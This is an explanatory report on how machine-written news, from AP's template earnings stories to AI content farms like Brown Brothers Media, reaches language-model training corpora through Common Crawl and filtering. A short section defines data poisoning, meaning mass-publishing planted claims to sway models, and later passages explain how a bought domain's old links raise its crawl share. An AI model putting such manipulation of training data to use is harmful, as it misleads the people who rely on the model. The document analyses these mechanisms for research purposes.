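# Machine-written news and the text that AI models learn from

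## How a news article becomes training text

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn mostly from text that developers collect from the public web, and news makes up a good part of that text. Software has written some of the news since about 2010. The early programs inserted figures from a database, such as a company's quarterly profit, into prewritten sentences. Since late 2022, publishers have also used language models, which can write a complete article on almost any subject. Text written by one generation of software can therefore end up in the training text for the next.

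Suppose a newspaper in a rural county publishes an article of about 450 words reporting that the council has voted, four to three, to close a bridge for repairs. A crawler collects the article without checking whether a reporter or a program wrote it.

### Pretraining

The first and largest stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text called the training corpus. Given "The council voted to close the" from a news article, the model assigns a probability to every token it knows. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, "bridge", and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that "bridge" would get a slightly higher probability next time. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens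 xₜ of the corpus. This formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, so if the article misreports the vote, the model learns to predict the error.

*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation study, describes the result as essentially a machine for continuing any sequence of tokens. Later stages, called fine-tuning, turn it into an assistant that follows instructions.

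Training corpora typically hold between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The bridge report would be roughly 600 tokens long, about the median for the news articles that *Infini-News* (2026) indexes. That is one part in 25 billion of a 15-trillion-token corpus, and developers usually train on the text only once or a few times. One article is therefore unlikely to leave a measurable trace. Thousands of articles with the same phrasing or the same mistake are more likely to leave one.

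### Which pages the crawler visits

Much of the web text in these corpora comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to give researchers the kind of web data that only large search companies then had. It publishes a new crawl about once a month and makes it free to anyone. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of Common Crawl's data. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawls. Studies of Common Crawl therefore cover only the part of the supply that outsiders can inspect.

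The crawler starts from a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023. Common Crawl ranks the domains in it mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a site by following links. To score a domain, it takes the smallest number of links that lead there from each other domain, divides 1 by each of those numbers, and adds the results. A site that links directly to a newspaper therefore adds 1 to the newspaper's score, and a site two links away adds a half. Pages that the crawler has never fetched, or has not fetched for some time, get extra points. The score determines whether a domain is included in the crawl and how many of its pages are, and Common Crawl adjusts the threshold until the crawl reaches its planned size.

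The bridge report's chances of being archived are not great. They depend on how many sites link to the county newspaper, and hardly at all on the report's quality. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, an average of about 64 pages each, but well-linked domains get far more than that. Just over a third of the pages were new to the archive, and the rest had been crawled before. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) models the archive as a core of well-linked pages that stays visible from crawl to crawl, plus a shell of pages that come and go. The bridge report almost certainly belongs to the shell, though the newspaper's front page might belong to the core.

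Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the dataset as a sample of the web and says that it does not generally hold whole sites. An article missed by one crawl can still enter a corpus, since developers usually combine many crawls, often reaching back years. Using old crawls also preserves mistakes, because Common Crawl cannot edit the files after publication. If the newspaper corrects the vote count the next morning, the archive keeps whichever version the crawler fetched.

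### What the crawler misses

Some publishers block Common Crawl's crawler with robots.txt, a file that lists the crawlers a site does not want and the pages they should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, and Common Crawl says it complies. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the largest domains in three well-known corpora. By April 2024, sites that fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler accounted for nearly 45% of the news tokens, up from 3% a year earlier. That figure overstates how much Common Crawl lost, because it includes sites that blocked only OpenAI's crawler. Among the largest domains of all kinds in one corpus, C4, sites that blocked OpenAI accounted for 25.9% of tokens, and sites that blocked Common Crawl accounted for 13.3%. *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the publishers'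 association Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, which also demanded that it remove protected material from its datasets.

Opting out appears to remove some kinds of news from training text much faster than others. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) traced state-funded media through the English part of FineWeb, a large public corpus that Penedo and colleagues built from Common Crawl. From late 2024, the number of pages from editorially independent broadcasters fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out, while the number from government-controlled outlets changed far less. By mid-2025, the controlled outlets supplied 93% of the state-media pages, based on 2025 judgements of which outlets are independent, or 82% based on 2022 judgements. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all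 English pages by then.

Paywalls keep some articles out of Common Crawl's archive but not others. If the newspaper's server holds back the text until a subscriber logs in, the crawler never receives it, and Pew Research Center says in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* that such sites are probably underrepresented in the archive for this reason. Many other news sites send the full article to every visitor and then run a script that hides it from those who have not paid. Common Crawl's crawler does not run the script, so it stores the whole article, as Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025 and PPC Land recounts in *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl answered in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that it does not log in anywhere or go behind paywalls. Both accounts can be accurate, because they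 differ over whether a script that hides text already delivered counts as a paywall. Publishers also often leave an article open for 7 to 30 days to attract search engines, and the crawler sometimes arrives in that window, according to a reply to Zhang (2025) by Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, in *Questions on News Common Crawl data*, a thread on the organisation's mailing list.

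Some sites load an article's text with a script. The crawler does not render JavaScript, as Siteline's *Common Crawl* notes, so it stores these pages with their menus but without the story.

### From stored page to tokens

If the crawler gets the bridge report, Common Crawl stores the raw page, including its menus, adverts and links to other stories. A developer's software then extracts the body text and filters it by language, quality, repetition and other criteria. If the text passes, it enters the corpus, where software splits it into tokens and the model trains on them along with the rest of the corpus.

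FineWeb removes near-duplicates within each monthly crawl but not across crawls, so an article that the crawler fetched in several months can appear several times and carry more weight in training. Li and colleagues counted 118 million state-media articles in the FineWeb corpora, but only 58 million after accounting for duplicates across the whole collection.

### How much of the corpus is news

Two audits give usable estimates of how much training text is news, one by website and the other by page. Longpre and colleagues had people label websites by purpose and estimated what share of each corpus came from news sites. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to label individual pages and applied it to 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. They define a news article as a report on current events by journalists at a news organisation. They put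 editorials, long reads and interviews in other categories, even when a newspaper published them.

| Text | What counts as news | Share of tokens | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | News sites | 11.5% (±3.9) | Longpre and colleagues |
| RefinedWeb | News sites | 16.8% (±10.8) | Longpre and colleagues |
| Dolma | News sites | 22.9% (±10.9) | Longpre and colleagues |
| Cleaned Common Crawl | News reports | 9.0% | Wettig and colleagues |
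| The same, after the FineWeb-Edu quality filter | News reports | 6.7% | Wettig and colleagues |
| The same, after the DCLM quality filter | News reports | 3.9% | Wettig and colleagues |

The margins in the first three rows are 95% intervals, and they are too wide for the ranking to mean much. News seems to make up about a tenth of the tokens in web text before heavy filtering and a few per cent afterwards. It is also concentrated among the big sites. News sites are half of the 2,000 largest domains in these corpora but only about 5% of domains picked at random, which again puts county newspapers at a disadvantage.

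These figures are old. C4 comes from a single crawl in April 2019, and the other two corpora in the site-level audit end in the first half of 2023, before most of the blocking and before language models had written much of the web. Developers often keep the make-up of their corpora secret, so outsiders can't say what share of the training text for late-2026 models is news. The label "news" also doesn't show who wrote a page. Wettig and colleagues' classifier uses only the page's address and text, so it could well put a competent imitation of a news report in the same category as a real one.

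Common Crawl also runs a news-only crawl. According to *Infini-News*, it held 1.36 billion articles, or about 1.19 trillion tokens, by April 2026. Baack found that only one of the 47 models had used it for training.

### Learning an article and looking it up

A chatbot that tells someone the bridge is closed may have been trained on the report, which would have left some trace in the model's weights. Or it may have searched the web when the question came in, fetched the newspaper's page and given the model the text along with the question. Engineers call this second method retrieval-augmented generation. It doesn't change the weights, and the next person to ask may get a different answer if the search finds a different page.

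An AI system can look up an article minutes after publication, but training on it has to wait for a crawl, a new corpus and a new model. An error from lookup goes away when the page is taken down, while an error learned in training can remain in the model's weights even after the newspaper has closed. Lookup and training can also use separate crawlers. OpenAI gathers training text with GPTBot and opens pages on a user's behalf with ChatGPT-User, so a publisher can block the first and allow the second.

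People often confuse training with lookup when they read evidence about chatbots. Someone asks a chatbot about a false story, the chatbot repeats it with a link to a dubious site, and a news outlet runs a headline saying that the site has corrupted the model's training. The test shows only that a search found the page. Li and colleagues tested lookup separately by giving models different countries' state media while asking about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of whichever country's media the model was given. Only the supplied text varied, so training cannot explain the shift.

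Switching off search helps to show an effect of training, but it does not settle where a claim came from. The model may have learned it from a fact-check that quoted it, or may have guessed. A better test is to train two models that are identical except for the text in question and compare them. Penedo and colleagues compare filters this way, using small models. Doing this routinely with the largest models is far too expensive, which is one reason good evidence about them is scarce.

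### Three different harms

Someone who worries about machine-written news in training text could be worrying about any of three things.

One possible effect of machine-written news in training text is a loss of variety. A program could write accurate council reports for a thousand counties using the same dozen sentence patterns. A model that learns from enough of this text may come to write less varied prose and handle unusual words and events less well. Researchers use the term model collapse when such losses build up over successive generations of models, each learning from the previous one's output. To test whether machine-written text causes a loss of variety, researchers could compare two models that differ only in how much of it their training text contained. The evidence would be that the model trained on more of it produced a measurably narrower range of text or was worse at predicting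 rare human writing.

False statements are a separate problem. For example, the program may wrongly report that the council voted to keep the bridge open, and the model then learns the error. Human reporters get votes wrong too, so machine-written news adds to the problem only if machines make more such errors or copy them across more sites. Evidence that a model learned an error this way would be a specific mistake in the training articles that the model repeats with search switched off, and that an otherwise identical model trained without those articles does not repeat.

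Deliberate planting, or data poisoning, means publishing text in order to influence models. For example, somebody might publish thousands of articles saying that a bridge has collapsed, hoping that models will repeat the story. The articles need not be machine-written, though software makes them much cheaper to produce, and the claims need not be false. Establishing this harm requires evidence that somebody placed the text to influence models, and a comparison of models trained with and without the text showing that it changed their answers.

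## The Associated Press's automated earnings reports

Years before language models could write a usable article, some newsrooms automated their most repetitive work with fill-in-the-blank programs called template systems. The best-documented case is the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency that supplies stories to newspapers and websites. In July 2014, it began publishing automated reports on companies' quarterly earnings. It produced them with Wordsmith, a program from Automated Insights of Durham, North Carolina, using figures from Zacks Investment Research.

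### From figures to sentences

A template system needs structured data, meaning facts in labelled fields, as in a spreadsheet. For example, when an invented company called Tarrow Pumps announces its third-quarter results, the data supplier sends a row of figures and the software runs tests on them. One test measures how far earnings per share differ from what analysts expected. Tarrow earned 31 cents per share and analysts expected 27, so the surprise is (31 − 27) / 27, or about 15%. If the editors count anything over 10% as a large surprise and anything under 2% as no surprise, Tarrow's result is a large surprise.

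| Figures | Result of the test | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Net income $12.4 million; a year earlier, $10.0 million | 24% higher | "up 24 percent" |
| Earnings per share 31 cents; forecast, 27 cents | 15% above: large surprise | "beats" in the headline, "well above" in the text |
| Revenue $210.5 million; forecast, $214 million | 1.6% below: no surprise | "in line with forecasts" |

For each result the editors have approved several phrases, and the software picks one, so that the stories don't all read alike. Then it puts the figures into the slots:

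> **Tarrow Pumps beats 3Q profit forecasts**
>
> DAYTON, Ohio — Tarrow Pumps Inc. earned $12.4 million in the third quarter, up 24 percent from a year earlier. Its profit of 31 cents per share was well above the 27 cents analysts expected. Revenue of $210.5 million was in line with forecasts.

Revenue fell $3.5 million short of the forecast, but the story described it as "in line" because the gap was within the 2% threshold. Setting thresholds is therefore an editorial judgement that somebody makes once for thousands of stories. The software also cannot tell a wrong figure from a right one. If the forecast field had held 35 cents by mistake, the same rules would have produced an equally fluent story in which Tarrow Pumps missed its forecasts by a wide margin.

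AP's rules worked in much the same way, according to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*. Philana Patterson, an assistant business editor, settled on a handful of storylines with colleagues, and programmers at Automated Insights turned them into code. AP had to define exact ranges for large and small gaps between earnings and expectations. Wordsmith used those ranges to select wording and to determine whether a missed forecast belonged in the headline.

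The automated stories are easy to recognise. Business Insider's *The Era Of Robot-Generated Reports Has Begun* (2014) includes a sample about Disney that has much in common with a later Associated Press story about Netflix, *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts*. Their openings differ a little, but both give "the average estimate of" analysts "surveyed by Zacks" and compare the share price with its level at the start of the year and twelve months earlier. Both also end with a line crediting Automated Insights, which would make these stories easy to find in a corpus if the sites that carried them kept the line.

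### Other template systems

Around 2009, researchers and students at Northwestern University built StatsMonkey, a program that wrote accounts of baseball games from box scores and play-by-play records. The project led to Narrative Science, a Chicago company whose software, Quill, competed with Wordsmith. Quill wrote profiles of 52,000 schools for the investigative newsroom ProPublica. Most of the early drafts contained errors, usually because figures were in the wrong part of the story, and developers changed the code to prevent the same mistakes in later drafts.

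The Washington Post introduced its own system, Heliograf, at the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro, where it produced short updates on results and medals. That November the newspaper used it to report on hundreds of election races. Reporters could add their own paragraphs to Heliograf's stories.

### Ten times as many stories

AP's reporters had been writing about 300 earnings stories a quarter. In June 2014, the agency announced that it expected automation to raise that to as many as 4,400, each 150 to 300 words long (Colford, *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*). The first automated stories appeared in mid-July, and people checked each one before publication (Poynter, 2014). Output had passed 3,000 a quarter by January 2015, according to White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*. Later that year, AP was producing about 3,500 a quarter and publishing most of them without an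 editor reading them first.

Many of the additional stories were about small companies that AP's staff would never have covered. Reporters always added their own material to the stories on 80 large companies, and editors reviewed the stories on another 220. Local newspapers also added to the automated stories. The *Battle Creek Enquirer* in Michigan, for example, built its coverage of Kellogg's earnings on them. Anyone counting machine-written news from this period would have to decide how much human writing a story needs before it counts as human-written.

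AP said the software made fewer mistakes than human reporters, but Patterson declined to disclose the error rates behind that comparison. Patterson told White that testing had turned up a fair number of errors, and that almost all those left came from numbers somebody had entered wrongly at the start. Nieman Reports adds that Patterson could trace only two published errors to the algorithm. That would be an excellent record, since AP had probably published more than 10,000 automated stories by then, but it excludes errors caused by bad data. Those errors also matter for AI training, because a model can learn a false profit figure from a story whatever caused the mistake.

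### Sound template, wrong input

In July 2015 AP published a story headlined "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts". Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* compared it with other outlets' reports. AP had reported earnings of 6 cents per share against a forecast of 32 cents, but the correct forecast was 4 cents, which Netflix had beaten. Netflix had just split each of its shares into seven, and the data that Wordsmith received did not reflect the split.

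The story also reported a 71% fall in the share price, although the price had more than doubled since January. The split probably also explains that figure, because a price that doubles and is then divided by seven ends up at 29% of its starting level. Wordsmith had no rule to hold back a story with such an implausible number. AP issued a correction, and the *Los Angeles Times* and CNBC changed their copies, but Nieman Reports found that uncorrected versions stayed online elsewhere. A crawler could have collected those long after AP fixed the original.

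Quakebot, a template system at the *Los Angeles Times*, failed in the same way two years later. Ken Schwencke, a journalist and programmer there, introduced it in 2011. It read email alerts from the United States Geological Survey (USGS), checked each earthquake's magnitude and location against thresholds, and turned the alert into a few sentences, converting the depth in kilometres into the word "shallow" or "deep", for example. Stories then waited for an editor, partly because Schwencke knew that some alerts were false. Slate (2014) reported that when an earthquake shook Los Angeles in March 2014, Schwencke got out of bed, found the story ready and published it within about three minutes. The newspaper's staff had updated it 71 times by noon, so a crawler arriving that afternoon would have stored a mostly human-written article.

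By June 2017, a Quakebot story could appear without that wait. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the recorded location of a Santa Barbara earthquake from June 29, 1925, when they accidentally set off a USGS alert for a new magnitude 6.8 earthquake. One minute later, the *Los Angeles Times* automatically published a story and a tweet about it, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday* (2017). The newspaper soon had to retract the story, as CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* reports.

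The template turned the alert's figures into correct English, as designed, but the alert was dated June 29, 2025, eight years in the future. An editor might well have noticed, and a rule rejecting future dates would have stopped the story. Somebody has to think of such a rule beforehand, though, and few people would expect an earthquake alert to have a future date.

### 1.5 billion pieces

Automated Insights claimed to have produced 300 million pieces of content in 2013 and over 1.5 billion in 2016. Hardly any of that can have been news on the open web. If most of it had been, any crawl would have contained far more template text than work by human reporters. AP hoped to reach 4,700 earnings stories a quarter by the end of 2015, or 18,800 a year, which is about one for every 80,000 pieces Automated Insights counted for 2016.

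Much of the rest seems to have had very small audiences. The company wrote marketing reports for businesses and personalised recaps for players of Yahoo's fantasy football game, who manage imaginary teams of real players. One car-sales website used Wordsmith to describe the same vehicle differently to different buyers, with fuel economy for one and safety ratings for another. A web crawler wouldn't have been sent the fantasy recaps or been able to log in to read clients' reports, and it would probably have received only one version of each car page. Automated Insights published no breakdown of its total, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much was public, but the public news was clearly a tiny part.

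AP's stories spread on the public web, and Business Insider counted 163 websites carrying Automated Insights earnings reports within days of the launch. At 150 to 300 words each, a year's 18,800 stories come to roughly 5 million tokens. If every story entered the 156-billion-token C4 corpus once, they would make up about one part in 30,000 of it. If all 163 sites had carried every story and the crawler had fetched every copy, the share would be about half a per cent. The true share must be far lower, because local sites mostly wanted stories about local companies and the crawler fetches only a sample of pages.

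### What early audits counted

C4 very likely contains some template news. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that the *Los Angeles Times*, which published Quakebot's stories and carried AP's, was among the 25 websites that supplied the most tokens. But they looked for machine-written text only in the largest source, Google's patent site, and so did not check for automated news. More than a tenth of the site's patents in C4 came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English, and Google had translated many of those by machine.

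In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), Bahri, Metzler and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on 500 million English pages from Common Crawl to find badly written ones. They found machine translations and sites selling possibly automated essays to students. The detector, a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, was trained to recognise the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It would probably have missed most earnings stories because journalists had written their sentences in advance.

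The closest thing to a measurement is a count of near-duplicate documents in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). Near-duplicates made up 3.04% of the documents in C4 and 13.63% of those in RealNews, a corpus made only from news sites. In C4, much of this text was computer-generated and differed only in details such as names and dates. The paper's example is an advertisement for flights, with the cities and months changed. The higher figure for RealNews is weak evidence of template news, because many of its duplicates were the same article on several news sites.

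None of these studies counted template news, and no other published audit of the corpora from that period seems to include a count. The share of template news before 2022 is still known only from estimates like the one above.

### Repetition without invention

Repeated text in training data can do measurable harm. When Lee and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on C4, more than 1% of the tokens it produced without a prompt belonged to passages copied word for word from the training text. Removing duplicates before training cut that share about tenfold, and the resulting models predicted text at least as well. The experiment covered duplicates of every kind, including a 61-word passage about wedding designs that appeared more than 61,000 times, so it can't show what earnings stories alone would do. Near-duplicate removal, now a routine step, would catch most copies of one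 AP story on different sites, but it could easily miss stories about different companies because the names and figures interrupt their shared wording.

Those stories still add little to a model's command of language. Once a model has seen a few thousand of them, it predicts the fixed words almost perfectly, and training on another one hardly changes its weights except through the names and figures. It can still learn facts from them, most of them true. For a small company, the automated story may be the only news article about a given quarter, which makes it useful. But if a figure in it is wrong, the corpus may contain nothing that contradicts it.

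Template systems can spread an error widely, but they can't make up a fact that neither their data nor their prewritten sentences contain. The Tarrow Pumps story gives no reason for the rise in profit, because no field in the data holds one. Quakebot could report a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that never happened, but its template had no sentences about collapsed buildings or frightened residents, which a language model could make up from the same alert.

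## Brown Brothers Media and the growth of AI content farms

*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, a company that made a business of fabricated articles. The company bought established websites and, by the reporters' count, published many thousands of model-written articles a month on them. The investigation, published on the technology news site Futurism in September 2026, is the most detailed public account of an AI content farm, a site that publishes large numbers of model-written articles with little human oversight and without disclosing that a model wrote them.

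### How the company grew

Brown Brothers Media says it began in 2020, when three brothers from Melbourne combined the websites each had built. The company operates from Singapore. Many of its early freelance writers lived in Vietnam, the Philippines and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, where labour was cheap, according to AV Club's *Read This* summary of the investigation.

Former insiders told Futurism that the company dismissed a large share of its writers in the months before September 2024. In a follow-up, *You Know Those Three Brothers Who Buy Struggling News Sites* (2026), Harrison Dupré and Christian reported that the company had invented scores of reporters, experts and ordinary people and put their names on model-written articles. Some of the articles plagiarised real journalism, and others described made-up personal experiences.

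The company doesn't seem to have lost readers after losing its writers. It says its sites reached 20 million page views a month in March 2024 and 50 million that December. Outsiders can't check those figures, but traffic data that Futurism reviewed in 2026 showed about 64 million visits a month across the network. Since every visit includes at least one page view, that estimate is higher than the company's December 2024 figure, although it is for a later date.

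The company kept buying sites as it automated, including Silicon Canals, which covered European technology, and VegOut, a magazine about plant-based food. VegOut's founder, who had run it for about ten years, said the new owners had made it "just another AI-written content website". The company later added Space Daily, which gives 1995 as its founding year.

In April 2026, Brown Brothers Media described its work very differently in its *Editorial Guidelines*. AI tools could produce drafts, but editors would "substantially rewrite and verify" them, and a human editor would approve every article. The company also ruled out using AI for anything presented as first-hand reporting.

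The staff seems too small to keep those promises. Brown Brothers Media claimed "25+" editors and writers in *Our Publications*. If "many thousands" of articles a month means 5,000, each of 25 people had to handle 200 a month, or roughly ten every working day. An editor could skim ten articles a day, but could hardly rewrite them all and check their sources.

### September 2026 and after

When the Futurism reporters began asking questions, the company started deleting large amounts of its content. It admitted, to varying degrees, that AI had assisted its writing, according to AV Club. Futurism concluded that AI had written much of the sites' content entirely.

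The investigation appeared on September 17. The next day, *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) listed the sites that Futurism had linked to the company. Several of them, including Hack Spirit, Ideapod and Global English Editing, are missing from the company's own list of 13 publications.

Most of the network's traffic seemed to come from Google. The network's articles often filled the top of the "For You" page in Google News, with many slight variations on one story. Google gave Futurism only a generic comment before publication and did not seem to take any lasting action. On September 30, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing, at least for now.

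By October 5 its sites had disappeared from Google News and were very hard to find through Google Search, according to a second-hand account, Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026). Even a search for a site's exact name brought up only its social media accounts, mentions on other sites, or unrelated organisations with the same name.

It is unclear what the company did next, and no outlet seems to have reported a relaunch, a sale or a permanent closure. Silicon Canals' *Masthead*, an undated page that was online after the halt, still lists Brown Brothers Media as the publisher and the three brothers as co-publishers. It also states that named bylines belong to real people who approved publication under their names.

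### Why it pays

The business depends on articles that cost almost nothing. In June 2024, a reporter for 404 Media spent $365.63 on an automated news site that a freelancer built with ChatGPT. The site published 53 articles in one day. At that pace it would publish 1,590 in a month, and the purchase price would work out to 23 cents an article after a month and about 2 cents after a year, not counting running costs. At $10 per million tokens of output, using a model to write a 600-token article would add 0.6 cents.

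Next, the operator needs readers, who can arrive through search engines and news feeds without knowing the site's name. A French study of such sites by GESTE (2025), an association of online publishers, found that more than three quarters of visits came from Google. An established site has an advantage in search because search engines have years of evidence that people link to it and read it.

The sites make money from these visits through advertising. When someone opens a page, the site's software offers each advertising space on an automated market. Advertisers' software bids within a fraction of a second, and the winner's advertisement appears. Advertisers usually bid for a type of reader and may never learn which site they paid. In October 2025, for example, a content farm called News 24 falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship, although Coca-Cola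 was not a sponsor. The story carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and several other large companies, according to NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

If a site earns $5 for every thousand page views, an article that cost 23 cents pays for itself after 46 views, while one that cost $50 from a freelancer needs 10,000. The operator of a content farm can therefore make money from articles that hardly anyone reads, and has little reason to stop at one version of a story. At that assumed rate, 50 million page views a month would bring Brown Brothers Media $250,000. The company says that most of its revenue comes from display advertising but has not published the amount.

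DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising, found that monthly advertising requests from pages it classed as AI "slop" rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September (Flynn and Fischer, 2026, *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*). In the second quarter, there were more than five times as many such sites as a year earlier, and their traffic had quadrupled.

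A request is only an offer to show an advertisement, and one page view can produce several, so these figures do not measure readers or income. They also seem to cover only part of the market. With three advertising spaces on each page, Brown Brothers Media's claimed traffic alone would generate 150 million requests a month, most of DoubleVerify's total for January. Either DoubleVerify did not classify most of the company's pages as slop, or it saw only some of their requests.

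Some operators earn money by selling links instead. Search engines treat a link as a sign that a page is worth visiting, so businesses pay for links that might raise their ranking, even from sites with almost no readers. Waugh (2025) reported in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* that the people behind French content farms were mostly specialists in search rankings. They either sold links or aimed for advertising revenue from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles.

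Other companies have bought old names for similar reasons. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, described a British company, Clickout Media, that acquired news sites and used their standing with Google to promote online casinos. In some cases it replaced the sites' journalists with AI-powered writers. Kate Knibbs of *WIRED* traced more than 2,000 taken-over sites, including the former site of the Hong Kong newspaper *Apple Daily*, to one entrepreneur in Serbia, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*.

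### From 49 sites to 3,006

NewsGuard published its first count of AI content farms in May 2023, which found 49 sites. Its analysts searched for phrases that chatbots often produce, then used text classification to confirm that software had written most or all of a site, according to *The rise of AI-generated news websites* from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Rappler reported that all 49 sites had published at least one error message of the kind ChatGPT produces, such as "as an AI language model". The method would have missed sites whose owners deleted those messages.

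The total soon reached 125, and NewsGuard introduced a formal definition with four criteria:

1. There is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial part of the site's content.
2. There is strong evidence that the site publishes it without significant human oversight.
3. The site's presentation would lead an average reader to assume that people write it.
4. The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

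NewsGuard had found 150 sites by the time it opened a public tracking page later in 2023. In March 2026 it announced a total of 3,006 and a new system for finding such sites. Software from Pangram Labs, which makes an AI-text detector, now looks for sites with a substantial amount of model-written text, and NewsGuard's analysts check the results and remove false positives. The total was still 3,006 when NewsGuard updated its tracking page on March 17, according to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues in *AI Tracking Center*.

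The 2026 announcement lists only three criteria. NewsGuard dropped the requirement for evidence that human oversight was missing, so a site whose editors read every article could now qualify if it hid its use of AI. The detector can also find sites that never published a chatbot error message. The increase from 49 to 3,006 therefore reflects a wider definition and better detection as well as growth in the number of sites.

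NewsGuard also said its total had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. At that rate, it would add 3,600 to 6,000 sites in a year, more than its whole list. Either the growth had accelerated recently or the new system was finding sites that analysts had missed, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

Some sites on the list were created for political influence rather than money. NewsGuard linked 358 of the 3,006 to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

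### Manach's 15,000 sites

The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has compiled a much longer list. Early in 2024, Google's alert service began sending him articles from unfamiliar news sites, credited to journalists who turned out not to exist (Jordaan, 2026, *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*). Some articles were translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, and others were AI paraphrases of real journalists' work.

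Manach had found more than 4,000 sites by July 2025, mostly in French but with at least 100 in English. A year later the list held more than 15,000 French-language sites. Fewer than 300 operators ran most of them, often as link farms, which are groups of sites that exist largely to link to one another or to paying clients. These links probably helped the list grow, since finding one site in a farm can lead an investigator to many others.

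GESTE reported that a group of these AI sites reached 15.7 million people a month, nearly a quarter of the French population. Médiamétrie, which measures media audiences in France, produced the figure using its internet panel, which has 20,000 members according to Next (2025), the technology site Manach writes for. An update from GESTE (2026) found that each visitor to the AI sites viewed only a third as many pages as visitors to traditional media did.

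### Why the totals differ

Manach's list is about five times as long as NewsGuard's, even though it covers only one language. Little of the gap is due to the lists' different dates, because four more months at 500 new sites a month would have brought NewsGuard's list to only about 5,000 sites by July 2026.

The size of a count depends heavily on whether it covers websites or publishers. An operator with 50 nearly identical sites adds 50 to a list of websites but only one to a list of publishers. Fewer than 300 businesses run most of Manach's 15,000 sites. Even a single owner's sites can be hard to count. Futurism's list of Brown Brothers Media sites, for example, differs from the company's own.

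NewsGuard looks for news and information sites that could mislead an average reader, and its analysts review each one before listing it. Manach follows networks of sites, many of which may exist more for search engines than for readers. Neither list comes from a random sample of the web, so both totals count only the sites that were found, and the true number could be far higher. The Serbian entrepreneur's 2,000 sites alone would make up two thirds of NewsGuard's total if its analysts had listed them all.

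Some publications are also hard to classify. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one writer using AI produced most of Quartz, an established business news site, publishing more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes for each story. Quartz's classification would depend on whether this was significant human oversight under NewsGuard's 2023 definition, and mainly on whether the site clearly disclosed its use of AI under the 2026 definition.

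### Old links and the training corpus

For model training, the number of content farms matters less than how many of their pages a crawler collects. If every site on Manach's list had its own domain and supplied 64 pages, the average per domain in Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl, the list would account for 960,000 pages, or about one in 2,300 pages in the crawl. NewsGuard's 3,006 sites would account for about one in 11,000. The crawler would probably collect fewer pages than average from a new site with few links, even if the site published hundreds of articles a day.

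A bought site could score much higher because it keeps the old links to its domain. In harmonic centrality, Common Crawl's main ranking measure, each domain that can reach a site adds one point divided by the number of links needed to get there. An operator who creates 50 new sites and links them all to one another adds only 49 points to each. If a large newspaper once linked to Space Daily, and nine million domains could reach the newspaper within two links, they could all reach Space Daily within three. Each would add at least a third of a point, so that one link would add at least three million points.

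Space Daily has had three decades to collect such links, so whoever buys the domain probably also gets more space in the archive. Google's action against Brown Brothers Media would not directly change this, because harmonic centrality depends on links between sites, not on Google's search results. Articles the company deleted may also survive in earlier crawls.

The site's reputation could help its articles again at the filtering stage, if a developer favours domains from a list of trusted publications compiled before the sale. Removing near-duplicates might not help much, because a language model can write the same false story in twenty different ways. If all twenty stayed in the training data, the claim would appear there as if many writers had reported it.

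This account of what happens to a bought site is an inference from how crawlers and filters work, not a measured result. Researchers could test it by comparing how many pages Common Crawl collected from sites such as VegOut and Space Daily before and after their sale, and then running those pages through widely used filters.

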